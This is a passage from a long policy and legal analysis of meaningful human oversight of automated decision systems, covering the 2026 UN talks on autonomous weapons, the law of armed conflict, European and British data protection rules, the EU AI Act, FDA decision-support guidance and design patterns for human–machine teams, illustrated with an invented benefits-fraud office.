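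Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, criticized the focus on human control at the moment of attack for a different reason. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019), she argued that people at that moment are slow, tired, short of information and prone to trust the machine too much, so a rule that requires a person there may give less protection than it seems to. She proposed that governments certify the weapon instead. People would test it rigorously before use and approve it only for the conditions in which it had worked.

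Autonomous weapons can be hard to certify. A weapon that flies to a fixed, known target could pass, but one that has to recognise people or vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings is much harder to certify, because computer vision can fail badly on scenes unlike those in its training data.

Cummings and the campaigners mainly disagree about whether a test can replace judgement about a particular case. A test measures the error rate over many cases, and that may be enough when the target is an incoming missile. But a commander can't learn from it whether a particular truck now carries wounded soldiers, unless the testers foresaw that case and the weapon can detect it. In the invented office, a test would have revealed the one-in-four figure before the first claim arrived. That is a strong reason to run one, but an officer would still have to ask the hospital patient why the form was late.

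### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States uses its own phrase in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which requires the department's weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. Sari (2026), a working paper by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, uses the revised version. Officials chose "appropriate" for its flexibility, because in their view the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon.

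"Judgment" is also looser than "control". The department takes it to mean that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not steer it by hand. This is close to what Ekelhof described. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

The phrase alone sets no minimum, but the rest of the directive sets requirements that people can check. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These requirements are a modest version of what Cummings wanted, and they are more useful to a builder than the phrase itself.

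### What the UN's experts drafted

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on a shared draft. Their mandate was to agree by consensus on the "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

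The group's December 2025 draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), does not use the campaigners' word "meaningful". Its phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which falls between the American wording and the campaigners'. Delegates also disagreed about what that phrase meant. In 2025 the Chair asked them whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Ekelhof raises the same question. During the last session, campaigners held a side event whose title ended with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", according to the UNODA meeting page.

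Paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft went furthest towards telling an army what to do. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch listed its four parts on 1 September in a statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026):

- **A responsible chain of command**, so that a person can assess whether an attack meets legal duties and ethical considerations.
- **Limits on use**, covering the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of attacks.
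- **Human-only changes**, so that the system cannot alter its own targets or mission parameters.
- **A way to stop it**, by deactivating or neutralising the system.

Each of these has a counterpart in the invented office. A named manager could answer for the tool, limit how many claims it flags each week, be the only person able to change the threshold, and have a working switch to turn it off. An office could write all four measures into a contract now, but they govern the tool and would give the officer no information about a particular claim.

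### What survived on 4 September

The experts adopted their final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026 after changes in the last week. Human Rights Watch blamed certain states, naming Russia and the United States, for weakening it. The table compares the earlier drafts with the final report.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Words for control | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
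| Parts that make up one weapon system | Components "functionally integrated" with a weapon | Weapons and components "operating together" |
| Law that applies | International law, in particular the law of armed conflict | The law of armed conflict alone |
| Ethics | People assess ethical considerations as well as legal duties | No reference |
| How the technology must behave | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | None of these words; people must be able to understand the system's use and expected effects |
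| Design and development | Several references | No reference |

The requirement of control stayed in the report. When In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting a week later, he described a requirement of control and human judgement and a specification of how people exercise it, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Turkey's remarks on the last afternoon suggest that the report also kept a limit on mission parameters. Turkey put on record its understanding that paragraph 36(d) allows a weapon to act by itself within parameters that a person has already authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. It probably would not have needed to record this if the paragraph had not limited mission parameters.

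The new word order matters less than it may seem. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control", because "control" alone could mean control by a machine. Greece also preferred the old wording, but its delegate told the United Nations meeting that Greece accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control.

Losing "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" is more serious. Roff and Moyes had put predictability and reliability first, and Mexico told the United Nations talks that predictability, explainability and traceability were foundations of meaningful human control. The new wording, "people can understand its expected effects", keeps part of the idea, because nobody can understand the expected effects of a wholly unpredictable weapon. But it is harder to test, whereas a supplier can test for reliability and build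 in a record that lets investigators trace a decision. The report also no longer mentions the design stage, when engineers could still change the system.

### Who wants what

Nearly all the states and organisations in Geneva accept that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough.

**Russia** holds that existing law fully covers these weapons and sees no convincing case for further limits or bans. It told the preparatory meeting that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war. It says human control is important for obeying the law, but wants each state to choose the form of that control.

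**The United States** also argues that existing law suffices. In early October it proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

**Turkey** joined the consensus with conditions, which its delegate read out before the report was adopted, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey's conditions were that the references to control and human judgement must not create a new legal standard or require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also opposes using the report as a step towards a binding treaty. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and did not want the word "must" in the report to impose that treaty's duties on it.

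**Austria** accepted the report, although the outcome was well below its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It wanted states to start negotiating a protocol at once because it thought another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

**The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)**, which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or limit, and those that target people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC doubts that there are realistic battles in which autonomous weapons could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law, since fighters may be wounded or surrendering. It would let other autonomous weapons strike only targets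 that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because a civilian bus that carried soldiers yesterday may be carrying civilians when the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts from the talks included this limit, but the July 2026 draft did not. In *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published after the talks ended, the ICRC was still pressing for the ban on weapons that target people.

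**Human Rights Watch** agrees about weapons that target people and wants the text to refer to human rights law as well, because police forces could buy such weapons and the law of armed conflict does not govern ordinary policing. Human Rights Watch nevertheless called the weakened report a sufficient basis for negotiation.

Turkey could accept the text as long as it only restated existing duties, while the Red Cross wanted additions so that it would do more. Horowitz and Scharre were unsure whether human control was a new principle or an old one in new words, and that had become the main political question.

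Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so the case for relying on it is stronger than its critics sometimes acknowledge. But if each state decides for itself what control the law requires, one state may consider a weapon lawful that another would never use, and no shared text settles which is right.

### A large majority and a consensus rule

On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. According to a French researcher quoted in Excélsior, China is deliberately ambiguous and says it will favour a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

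The majority could not get its way in Geneva, because the 128 parties to the Convention decide by consensus and any one of them can block an agreement. Brazil, Austria and five other countries failed in their attempt to open negotiations at the Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years. On 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported.

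The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should bind states. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because states have moved from discussing elements of an instrument to drafting one but may end up with guidelines or nothing.

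The Convention's members have agreed on a ban by consensus before, when they prohibited blinding lasers in 1995. But when the same process stalled over landmines, frustrated countries left it and wrote the Ottawa Convention on their own (WGCU, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, 2026). The United States never ratified that treaty but over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles, so a treaty without the major powers may still have some influence on them.

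### Why most advisory systems fall outside

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with resulting loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This description does not cover software that analyzes images and proposes targets to an officer but cannot fire, or a drone whose pilot chooses the target and fires remotely. The AI-assisted targeting that armies already use, in Gaza for example, therefore falls largely outside the description.

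American policy makes a similar distinction. Directive 3000.09 has a separate class of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. These include guided missiles that steer themselves to a target after launch. The phrase about appropriate judgement covers these weapons too, so in this respect the American rule is broader than the UN text, though the same does not hold for targeting software that is not part of a weapon.

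Under paragraph 25, a weapon might fall outside the definition even if a person only presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, because a human being has intervened. The paragraph sets no standard for how much the person must know or do for an action to count as intervention. A state could therefore avoid the rules on control by replacing an autonomous weapon with a system that makes recommendations and an officer who approves every one, even though this provides less control than the rules require.

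Three features of the text make the border less sharp:

- **Capability.** The Chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers intended. Some systems can fire by themselves but have a setting that makes them ask first. On his reading, these would seem to fall inside even on a day when a person approves every shot.
- **Networks.** Aurel Sari warns, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), that "operating together" is looser than "functionally integrated". A weather station that sends data to a missile battery was outside the old wording, since the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, sensors and analytical software may count as parts of a weapon system just because they can contribute to an attack by an autonomous weapon. The Chair thought the two phrases meant the same.
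- **Groups of targets.** If the people planning an attack pick out a particular formation themselves, the Chair's explanation places the weapon outside the definition. If they name only a category, such as enemy tanks, and the weapon decides which objects to attack, it is inside.

The border matters to builders because states must also review whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would be lawful. This duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group takes its name. Sari points out that software that isn't itself a weapon might need this review if it counts as a component of one, and that it isn't clear whether the drafters intended this.

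A supplier can avoid most of this uncertainty by building a system that physically cannot pass its result to a weapon, a choice that Klonowska's distinction on the Woodcock panel already suggests. Such a system is decision support under any reading. If the system could pass its result to a weapon and a person is placed in between only for now, a software update could turn it into something else. The same is true of the invented tool, where a supplier who builds a connection to the payment system and leaves it switched off has built a different product from one who never builds it.

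### What the law still asks of the person who decides

An officer with a recommended target on the screen is under the law of armed conflict whether or not the software counts as a weapon. The main duties, which Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2026) summarises, are to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take feasible precautions to protect them. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I puts the precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

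1. do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one;
2. choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least keep it as low as they feasibly can;
3. refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage;
4. cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

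The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the protocol. Many lawyers regard its central rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, though states dispute to what extent they are.

If the software recommends a strike on the Red Cross's bus because a sensor detected soldiers boarding it yesterday, the officer's first duty is to find out whether the bus is still a military target. To do that, they need to know what the recommendation is based on and how old the sighting is. A score of 90% without a date doesn't help them. Even if the identification is correct, the third duty means the officer must still consider how many civilians are on the street and the value of the attack. The fourth duty continues after approval, so the officer needs fresh information and a way to call off the attack.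 If the soldiers get out with their hands up, they are no longer lawful targets, regardless of the earlier recommendation.

A recommendation can be part of the verification, but its value depends on how often the software is right. If three in four recommendations were wrong, as with the invented benefits tool, an officer who knew this and approved a strike on the recommendation alone could hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify the target.

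"Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including the time and information available, and lawyers judge a commander by what a reasonable person would have done with the same information. An interface that hides the evidence and hurries the officer therefore reduces what the officer can feasibly check. This need not lower the legal standard, because the duties also bind the people who plan an attack. A commander who could have allowed ten minutes for checking but set up a process that allows twenty seconds has made a choice about precautions and should answer for it.

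These rules require the officer to verify, weigh and, if necessary, stop, but they contain almost nothing about the screen the officer uses. They leave it to armies and their suppliers to make those acts possible.

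## What civilian law and practice ask for

Civilian law can apply different rules to a decision depending on what part a person played in it. European data protection law treats a decision as automated if nobody took a meaningful part, and forbids it unless an exception applies. An organization can therefore avoid the strictest rules by adding a person to the process, and regulators and courts have had to work out when that person's part is meaningful.

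### When an aided decision becomes an automated one

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A commentator on Verfassungsblog (2023) finds three conditions in the article: there is a decision about a person, automated processing alone produces it, and it has such effects. Stopping someone's benefit clearly has legal effects, so whether the article applies to the invented office depends on whether its decisions are "solely" automated.

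There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Even then the organisation must protect the person's rights, and in two of the three cases the person can contest the decision before a human, as the law firm Mills & Reeve explains in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). A benefits office would probably need a law authorising the automation.

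The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together Europe's data protection authorities, rejected the literal reading of "solely" in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Under that reading, one click by an employee would be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. The Working Party required human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". A company whose employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles is still subject to Article 22, according to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. When someone asks for a human review, the reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*.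 In the invented office, that would include the hospital letter.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. Uber's system suspended drivers for low ratings or suspected fraud, and drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The authority found that no human had assessed the cases, according to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*. Uber has appealed. It says its policies include human reviews, according to Toby Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A policy of reviewing cases does not show that anybody reviewed a particular driver's case, so an office needs a record for each decision.

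### A score that counts as the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether Article 22 covers a credit score when the bank that buys it takes the final decision on the loan. The case is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the result. A bank refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a bad score. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that its customers took the decisions.

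The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted, there would be a gap in legal protection, according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. OQ could then get no explanation from the bank, which generally does not know how the score was calculated, or from the agency, which knows but did not make the decision.

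That gap closely resembles the one the tracing condition addresses, where engineers have the knowledge and officers have the responsibility. The court responded by giving the agency duties too. But it set no numerical threshold for "strongly", and whether a score is a decision depends on how its buyers use it, which the seller may not know. The judgment also concerns two separate organisations and a credit contract. Its reasoning would fit a benefits office that bought scores from another body, but if an office runs its own tool, there is no separate seller to treat as the decision-maker, so only its officers' involvement matters.

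### The United Kingdom puts "meaningful" into law

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and rewrote the rules on solely automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The word "meaningful", which Article 36 had offered diplomats as a placeholder, now has legal force in data protection law, and the regulator has to define it.

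The Act also made automation easier. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Organisations must inform people, hear their side, and give them a human review and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. If the invented office were British and gave its tool hospital dates so that it could excuse late forms, the tool would track the facts better, but it would be using health data. The office would then need explicit consent or narrow grounds of public interest to automate the decision, unless an officer took a meaningful part in it.

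The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, set out what that part involves in a draft of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
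- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects human review of every decision about a person. If a manager in the example office checked one flagged claim in ten, 585 of the 650 decisions would have no human involvement, and about 441 of those 585 would concern honest people. The review must also happen before the office applies the decision, and the office should keep a record of the review.

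Under data protection law, designing or building the system does not count as involvement, because designers cannot change a specific outcome. This differs sharply from Wood and Ekelhof's position in the weapons debate, because the law gives an individual a right concerning a particular decision.

The draft has an odd gap, however. The ICO does not regard a system as making a decision when it only applies a simple rule that a human set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An office that stopped every payment after a form was three weeks late might argue that its software only applied such a rule. The hospital patient would then lose their money with even less consideration than under the scoring tool.

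The ICO's example of sufficient involvement is also rather undemanding. A clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a personnel manager reviews the data and issues a warning. This counts as sufficient whether or not the manager asked why the employee was late.

Organisations apply the test of meaningful human involvement inconsistently, according to the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026). Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that many employers who claimed to review recruitment decisions did so superficially or unevenly, so applicants faced automated decisions without knowing it. The ICO is preparing a statutory code that courts will have to take into account, but lawyers do not expect it to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*.

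### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 22 mostly stops applying once a person takes a real part in the decision. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers many of the systems that Article 22 doesn't. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which may include systems that only support a human decision. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including public authorities' use of AI to assess entitlement to essential benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The invented tool would probably be on that list, whatever the officers using it did.

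Under Article 14, the company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risks, the setting and how independently the system acts. The people who oversee it must be able to do five things:

1. **Understand its capacities and limits**, and monitor it well enough to notice faults. The invented officers would need to know that one flag in four is right, and to have some way of noticing if the figure fell to one in ten.
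2. **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act mentions systems that give recommendations in particular. This is the weakest of the duties, because a supplier might meet it with a warning on the screen, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent the bias.
3. **Interpret the output correctly.** A fraud score of 80 could mean an 80% chance of fraud or only a score higher than those of 80% of other claims. An officer who confuses the two will misjudge most files.
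4. **Disregard, override or reverse the output**, or decide not to use the system at all. Reversing means more than refusing to sign. If the hospital letter arrives a week after the payment stopped, the officer must be able to restart it.
5. **Intervene or stop the system**, so that it halts in a safe state. Somebody has to decide what a safe state is. If the office's payment run needs a score for every claim, switching off the tool would stop the money of all 10,000 claimants.

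For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

These duties mainly concern design. A supplier could fulfil them and still sell the tool to an office that gives its officers no time to use any of the five abilities. Article 26 therefore requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how many of the system's mistakes those people must catch.

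An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed the delay partly because standards were late. It had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover human oversight, among other subjects. Once the EU has published the reference of such a standard, a supplier who follows it is presumed to comply.

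### American medical software, where reviewability is a way out

In the United States, whether decision-support software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a health professional can review the basis of its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance dated 29 January 2026, sets out the FDA's current reading of that law. To fall outside the definition, software must meet four criteria. It may not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information about patients or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional, not a patient. And it must enable the professional to review the basis of its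 recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on those recommendations.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, inputs, method, validation results and the data it relies on. The professional should be able to judge whether those data represent their own patients. For each patient, the software should show what is unknown, such as a missing test result. The FDA warns against overloading the professional and wants the most important information to come first.

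Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. A tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can therefore avoid device regulation, while one that predicts trouble within 24 hours cannot. The agency's 2022 guidance put this limit under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that neither version defines "time-critical".

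A list of treatment options meets the third criterion, but a specific directive does not. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends it, provided the software meets the other criteria.

This gives developers a commercial reason to show how they reached a recommendation, which a general duty of oversight does not. But the criterion concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do. The FDA says only that developers "may need" to test usability in some cases, and it no longer reviews software as a device once the software qualifies. Nobody has to show that clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, or that the usual explanations would let them. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk tool stays regulated however well its users can review its recommendations.

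### What clinics and cars added to the weapons debate

Philosophers and engineers had meanwhile applied the idea of meaningful human control to medicine and driving. Braun and colleagues, in *Primer on an ethics of AI-based decision support systems in the clinic* (2021), examined how such systems change the relations between people in a clinic, and therefore trust, transparency and responsibility. The weapons debate had treated the person affected by a decision mainly as a possible victim, but a patient has to consent to treatment and may know something that the record lacks, as the benefits claimant does.

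Before Calvert's general framework, Calvert and colleagues applied the tracking and tracing conditions to cars that drive themselves part of the time. The driver may have to take over at short notice, so control depends on whether the driver is attentive and practised enough to do so, as well as on the car, the road and the rules. Their work shows that a person can become less able to control a system because the system usually does the job.

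### Whether people can do what the law expects

All these rules rest on the assumption that a competent person with information and authority will correct the machine. Green doubts this and would regulate the institution first. Before an agency could use a tool, it would have to provide evidence and justify using an algorithm for that kind of decision at all. The public would then have to approve.

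In the invented office, the first stage could be a trial on old claims with known outcomes. If officers signed most of the honest ones, the office could not rely on them as a safeguard. The AI Act takes a small step in this direction by requiring public bodies to describe their oversight measures in an impact assessment before they use many high-risk systems, but a description doesn't show that the measures work. Green's second stage seems less secure than the first because benefit claimants are a minority, and voters who dislike fraud could approve a tool that harms honest claimants.

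The European Commission's Joint Research Centre produced some of the most relevant evidence. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes and played a game that showed how much of a loan they would pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not.

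The researchers then asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. 460 participants got no advice, 474 got advice from a fair model and 477 got advice from a generic one. The advice included a grade for each characteristic, so participants could see when a model marked someone down for being a woman. The researchers also warned the generic group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well.

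They followed the fair and the discriminatory advice equally often, but neither very closely. Even when the overall grades differed by two points, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the advice changed the pattern of their choices, because a weak influence in one direction added up over many decisions. Professionals without advice favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the bias against men disappeared but the bias against Italians did not. With the generic model, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

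Participants' own preferences biased their choices about as much with advice as without it. They overrode the advice so often that they earned no more than participants who had none, although most would have earned more by following either model throughout. This matters for the law because a reviewer can frequently disagree with a system and still not correct its errors.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported for this setting, but the experiment was a hard test of oversight. Pay depended on performance, not fairness, and the generic models were more accurate (92% against 85% in the banking task). Participants couldn't ask applicants anything and never learned whether their choices had been right. An office could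 change all these conditions. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals asked for better guidance on when to override and for feedback on results, though they also put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

### What oversight still offers

Supporters of oversight can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. A claimant who has lost their income needs someone who can hear their explanation and restore the money. The professionals in the experiment had the same information as the model, so they had little to add. A claimant who objects brings new information, which an officer can use even without a special talent for spotting errors. The claimant is also entitled to an answer from a person responsible for the decision.

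This is a good argument for a right to contest decisions, but it doesn't justify everything that offices call oversight. An appeal helps only people who know about it, understand it and can wait. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents whom the authorities wrongly pursued suffered serious harm before anyone put things right. Naming an officer also doesn't provide real responsibility if the officer could not have known better. An office that defends its reviewers on these grounds should therefore stop claiming that they prevent errors, and should give the people who hear appeals the power to reverse the decision.

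### The benefits office under these tests

Suppose the hypothetical office operates in the EU or Britain. In one month, its officers sign all 650 flagged cases. In another month, they read the files and refuse to sign 400 of the 490 honest cases, so they stop 250 payments, 160 of them to fraudulent claimants.

| Test | Officers sign all 650 | Officers refuse 400 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably an automated decision, which needs an exception and safeguards | Outside Article 22 if they had authority and considered the data |
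| SCHUFA, if another body sells the office the score | The score itself probably counts as the decision | The office follows 250 of 650 flags, far from "almost all" |
| UK test | No meaningful involvement, so safeguards apply, with stricter limits if the tool uses health data | Meaningful involvement if a review precedes every stopped payment |
| AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | Applies | Applies |
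| FDA's fourth criterion, by analogy | Depends on what the screen lets officers review | The same answer, since the criterion concerns the software |

Except for those that concern only the software, the tests separate the two months well. They are worse at detecting good judgement. If the officers had refused 400 cases at random, they would have released about 98 fraudulent claims and still stopped payments to about 188 honest people. Their refusal rate and the number of payments that followed a flag would be the same as in the careful month.

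## Dividing the work between person and system

The hypothetical benefits tool began as a model that separates fraudulent claims from honest ones. The office then assigned an officer to review its output, but nobody planned the officer's job, so the officer was left only to agree or disagree with the model's flags.

The supplier could have started from the officer's work instead. An officer who opens a file with a late form wants to know why it was late, whether this claimant usually sends forms on time, and whether anything else looks odd. A tool for that work might show the form next to the claimant's earlier ones and let the officer remove the lateness to see how far the score falls. Unlike a bare flag, it would let the officer look at the claim before the verdict, ask questions and test an innocent explanation, even if it used the same model.

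According to *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023), designers should build AI agents as interdependent teammates of their users, who must also examine their own reasoning. Instead, designers often keep a person in the loop to handle unexpected events, even when that person may be unable to do so, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) points out.

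### One model at four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper uses a ten-level scale for the deciding stage. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At successively higher levels, it suggests one option, carries out that option if a person approves, or gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At the highest level, it decides and acts without involving anyone.

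The invented fraud model could work at any of the four stages:

| Stage | What the model does | What is left for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Picks 650 claims for an officer to read | Reads each file and decides |
| Analysing | Marks what is unusual in a claim, such as a form three weeks late | Works out whether it matters |
| Deciding | Recommends stopping the payment | Accepts or refuses |
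| Acting | Stops the payment | Hears the complaint afterwards |

The model is equally accurate in every row, and 490 of its 650 picks are wrong. A wrong pick wastes some of an officer's reading time at the gathering stage, but takes away an honest claimant's income at the acting stage. This is a good reason to put a weak model early in the process, though early mistakes can be harder to see because nobody reads the 40 fraudulent claims that the model doesn't pick. Officers would also soon guess why a file had reached them, unless the office mixed in some claims at random.

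Parasuraman and colleagues thought that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. They wanted designers to judge a division of work first by its effects on people, including their workload, situation awareness and skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. For risky decisions in air traffic control, they recommended automating the gathering and analysis of information much more than the decisions themselves.

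### Five arrangements of control

The four stages describe what the machine does. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) starts from what the person must have in mind for control to be meaningful. Its arrangements differ in who exercises control, when, and over what. Three options for each give 27 combinations, and the paper describes five that matter most in the debate on military systems. The last column gives a counterpart for each in the invented office.

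| Pattern | What people need | Military example | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One person, in real time | An accurate picture of the situation, including who could be harmed | The operator of a small surveillance drone | An officer reads the file and decides |
| 2. A team, in real time | A picture that is complete across the team, even if no member has all of it | The pilot, sensor operator, coordinator and analyst of a Reaper drone | An officer and a medical adviser share what they know about a claim |
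| 3. Instructions beforehand | The ability to foresee the situations the machine will meet | The Harpy, which searches for a specified type of radar for up to two hours and attacks it | A manager forbids flags for lateness alone |
| 4. A goal set beforehand | Foresight, and an understanding of how the machine turns the goal into actions | Fictional assassination drones that receive a picture of a face | A manager tells the tool to reduce losses and lets it choose how |
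| 5. Human–machine teaming | Trust that the machine has earned | Two soldiers and two robot dogs search a house | Officer and tool pass a claim back and forth |

Higher numbers on the list mean more complexity, not better control. Moving up requires a more sophisticated machine and makes it harder to say who is responsible, so Van Diggelen and colleagues want a compelling reason for doing it. The reason might be that a machine has to act too fast for a person to follow, keep radio silence or work with a broken connection, or that there are too many machines to steer. Only the last reason, volume, applies to the invented office, which can't have an officer read all of its 10,000 claims a month.

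Their test for the third pattern is whether the person foresaw what happened. If a drone photographs a village along a route chosen to avoid the sacred buildings, a person has already made the moral choice. But if the drone meets a funeral procession that nobody foresaw, the person may have lost control. The hospital patient with the late form is the same kind of unforeseen case for the office.

The 2025 paper judged the fifth pattern not yet feasible. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the pattern also requires people to have good grounds for trusting the machine, and those grounds take time to establish.

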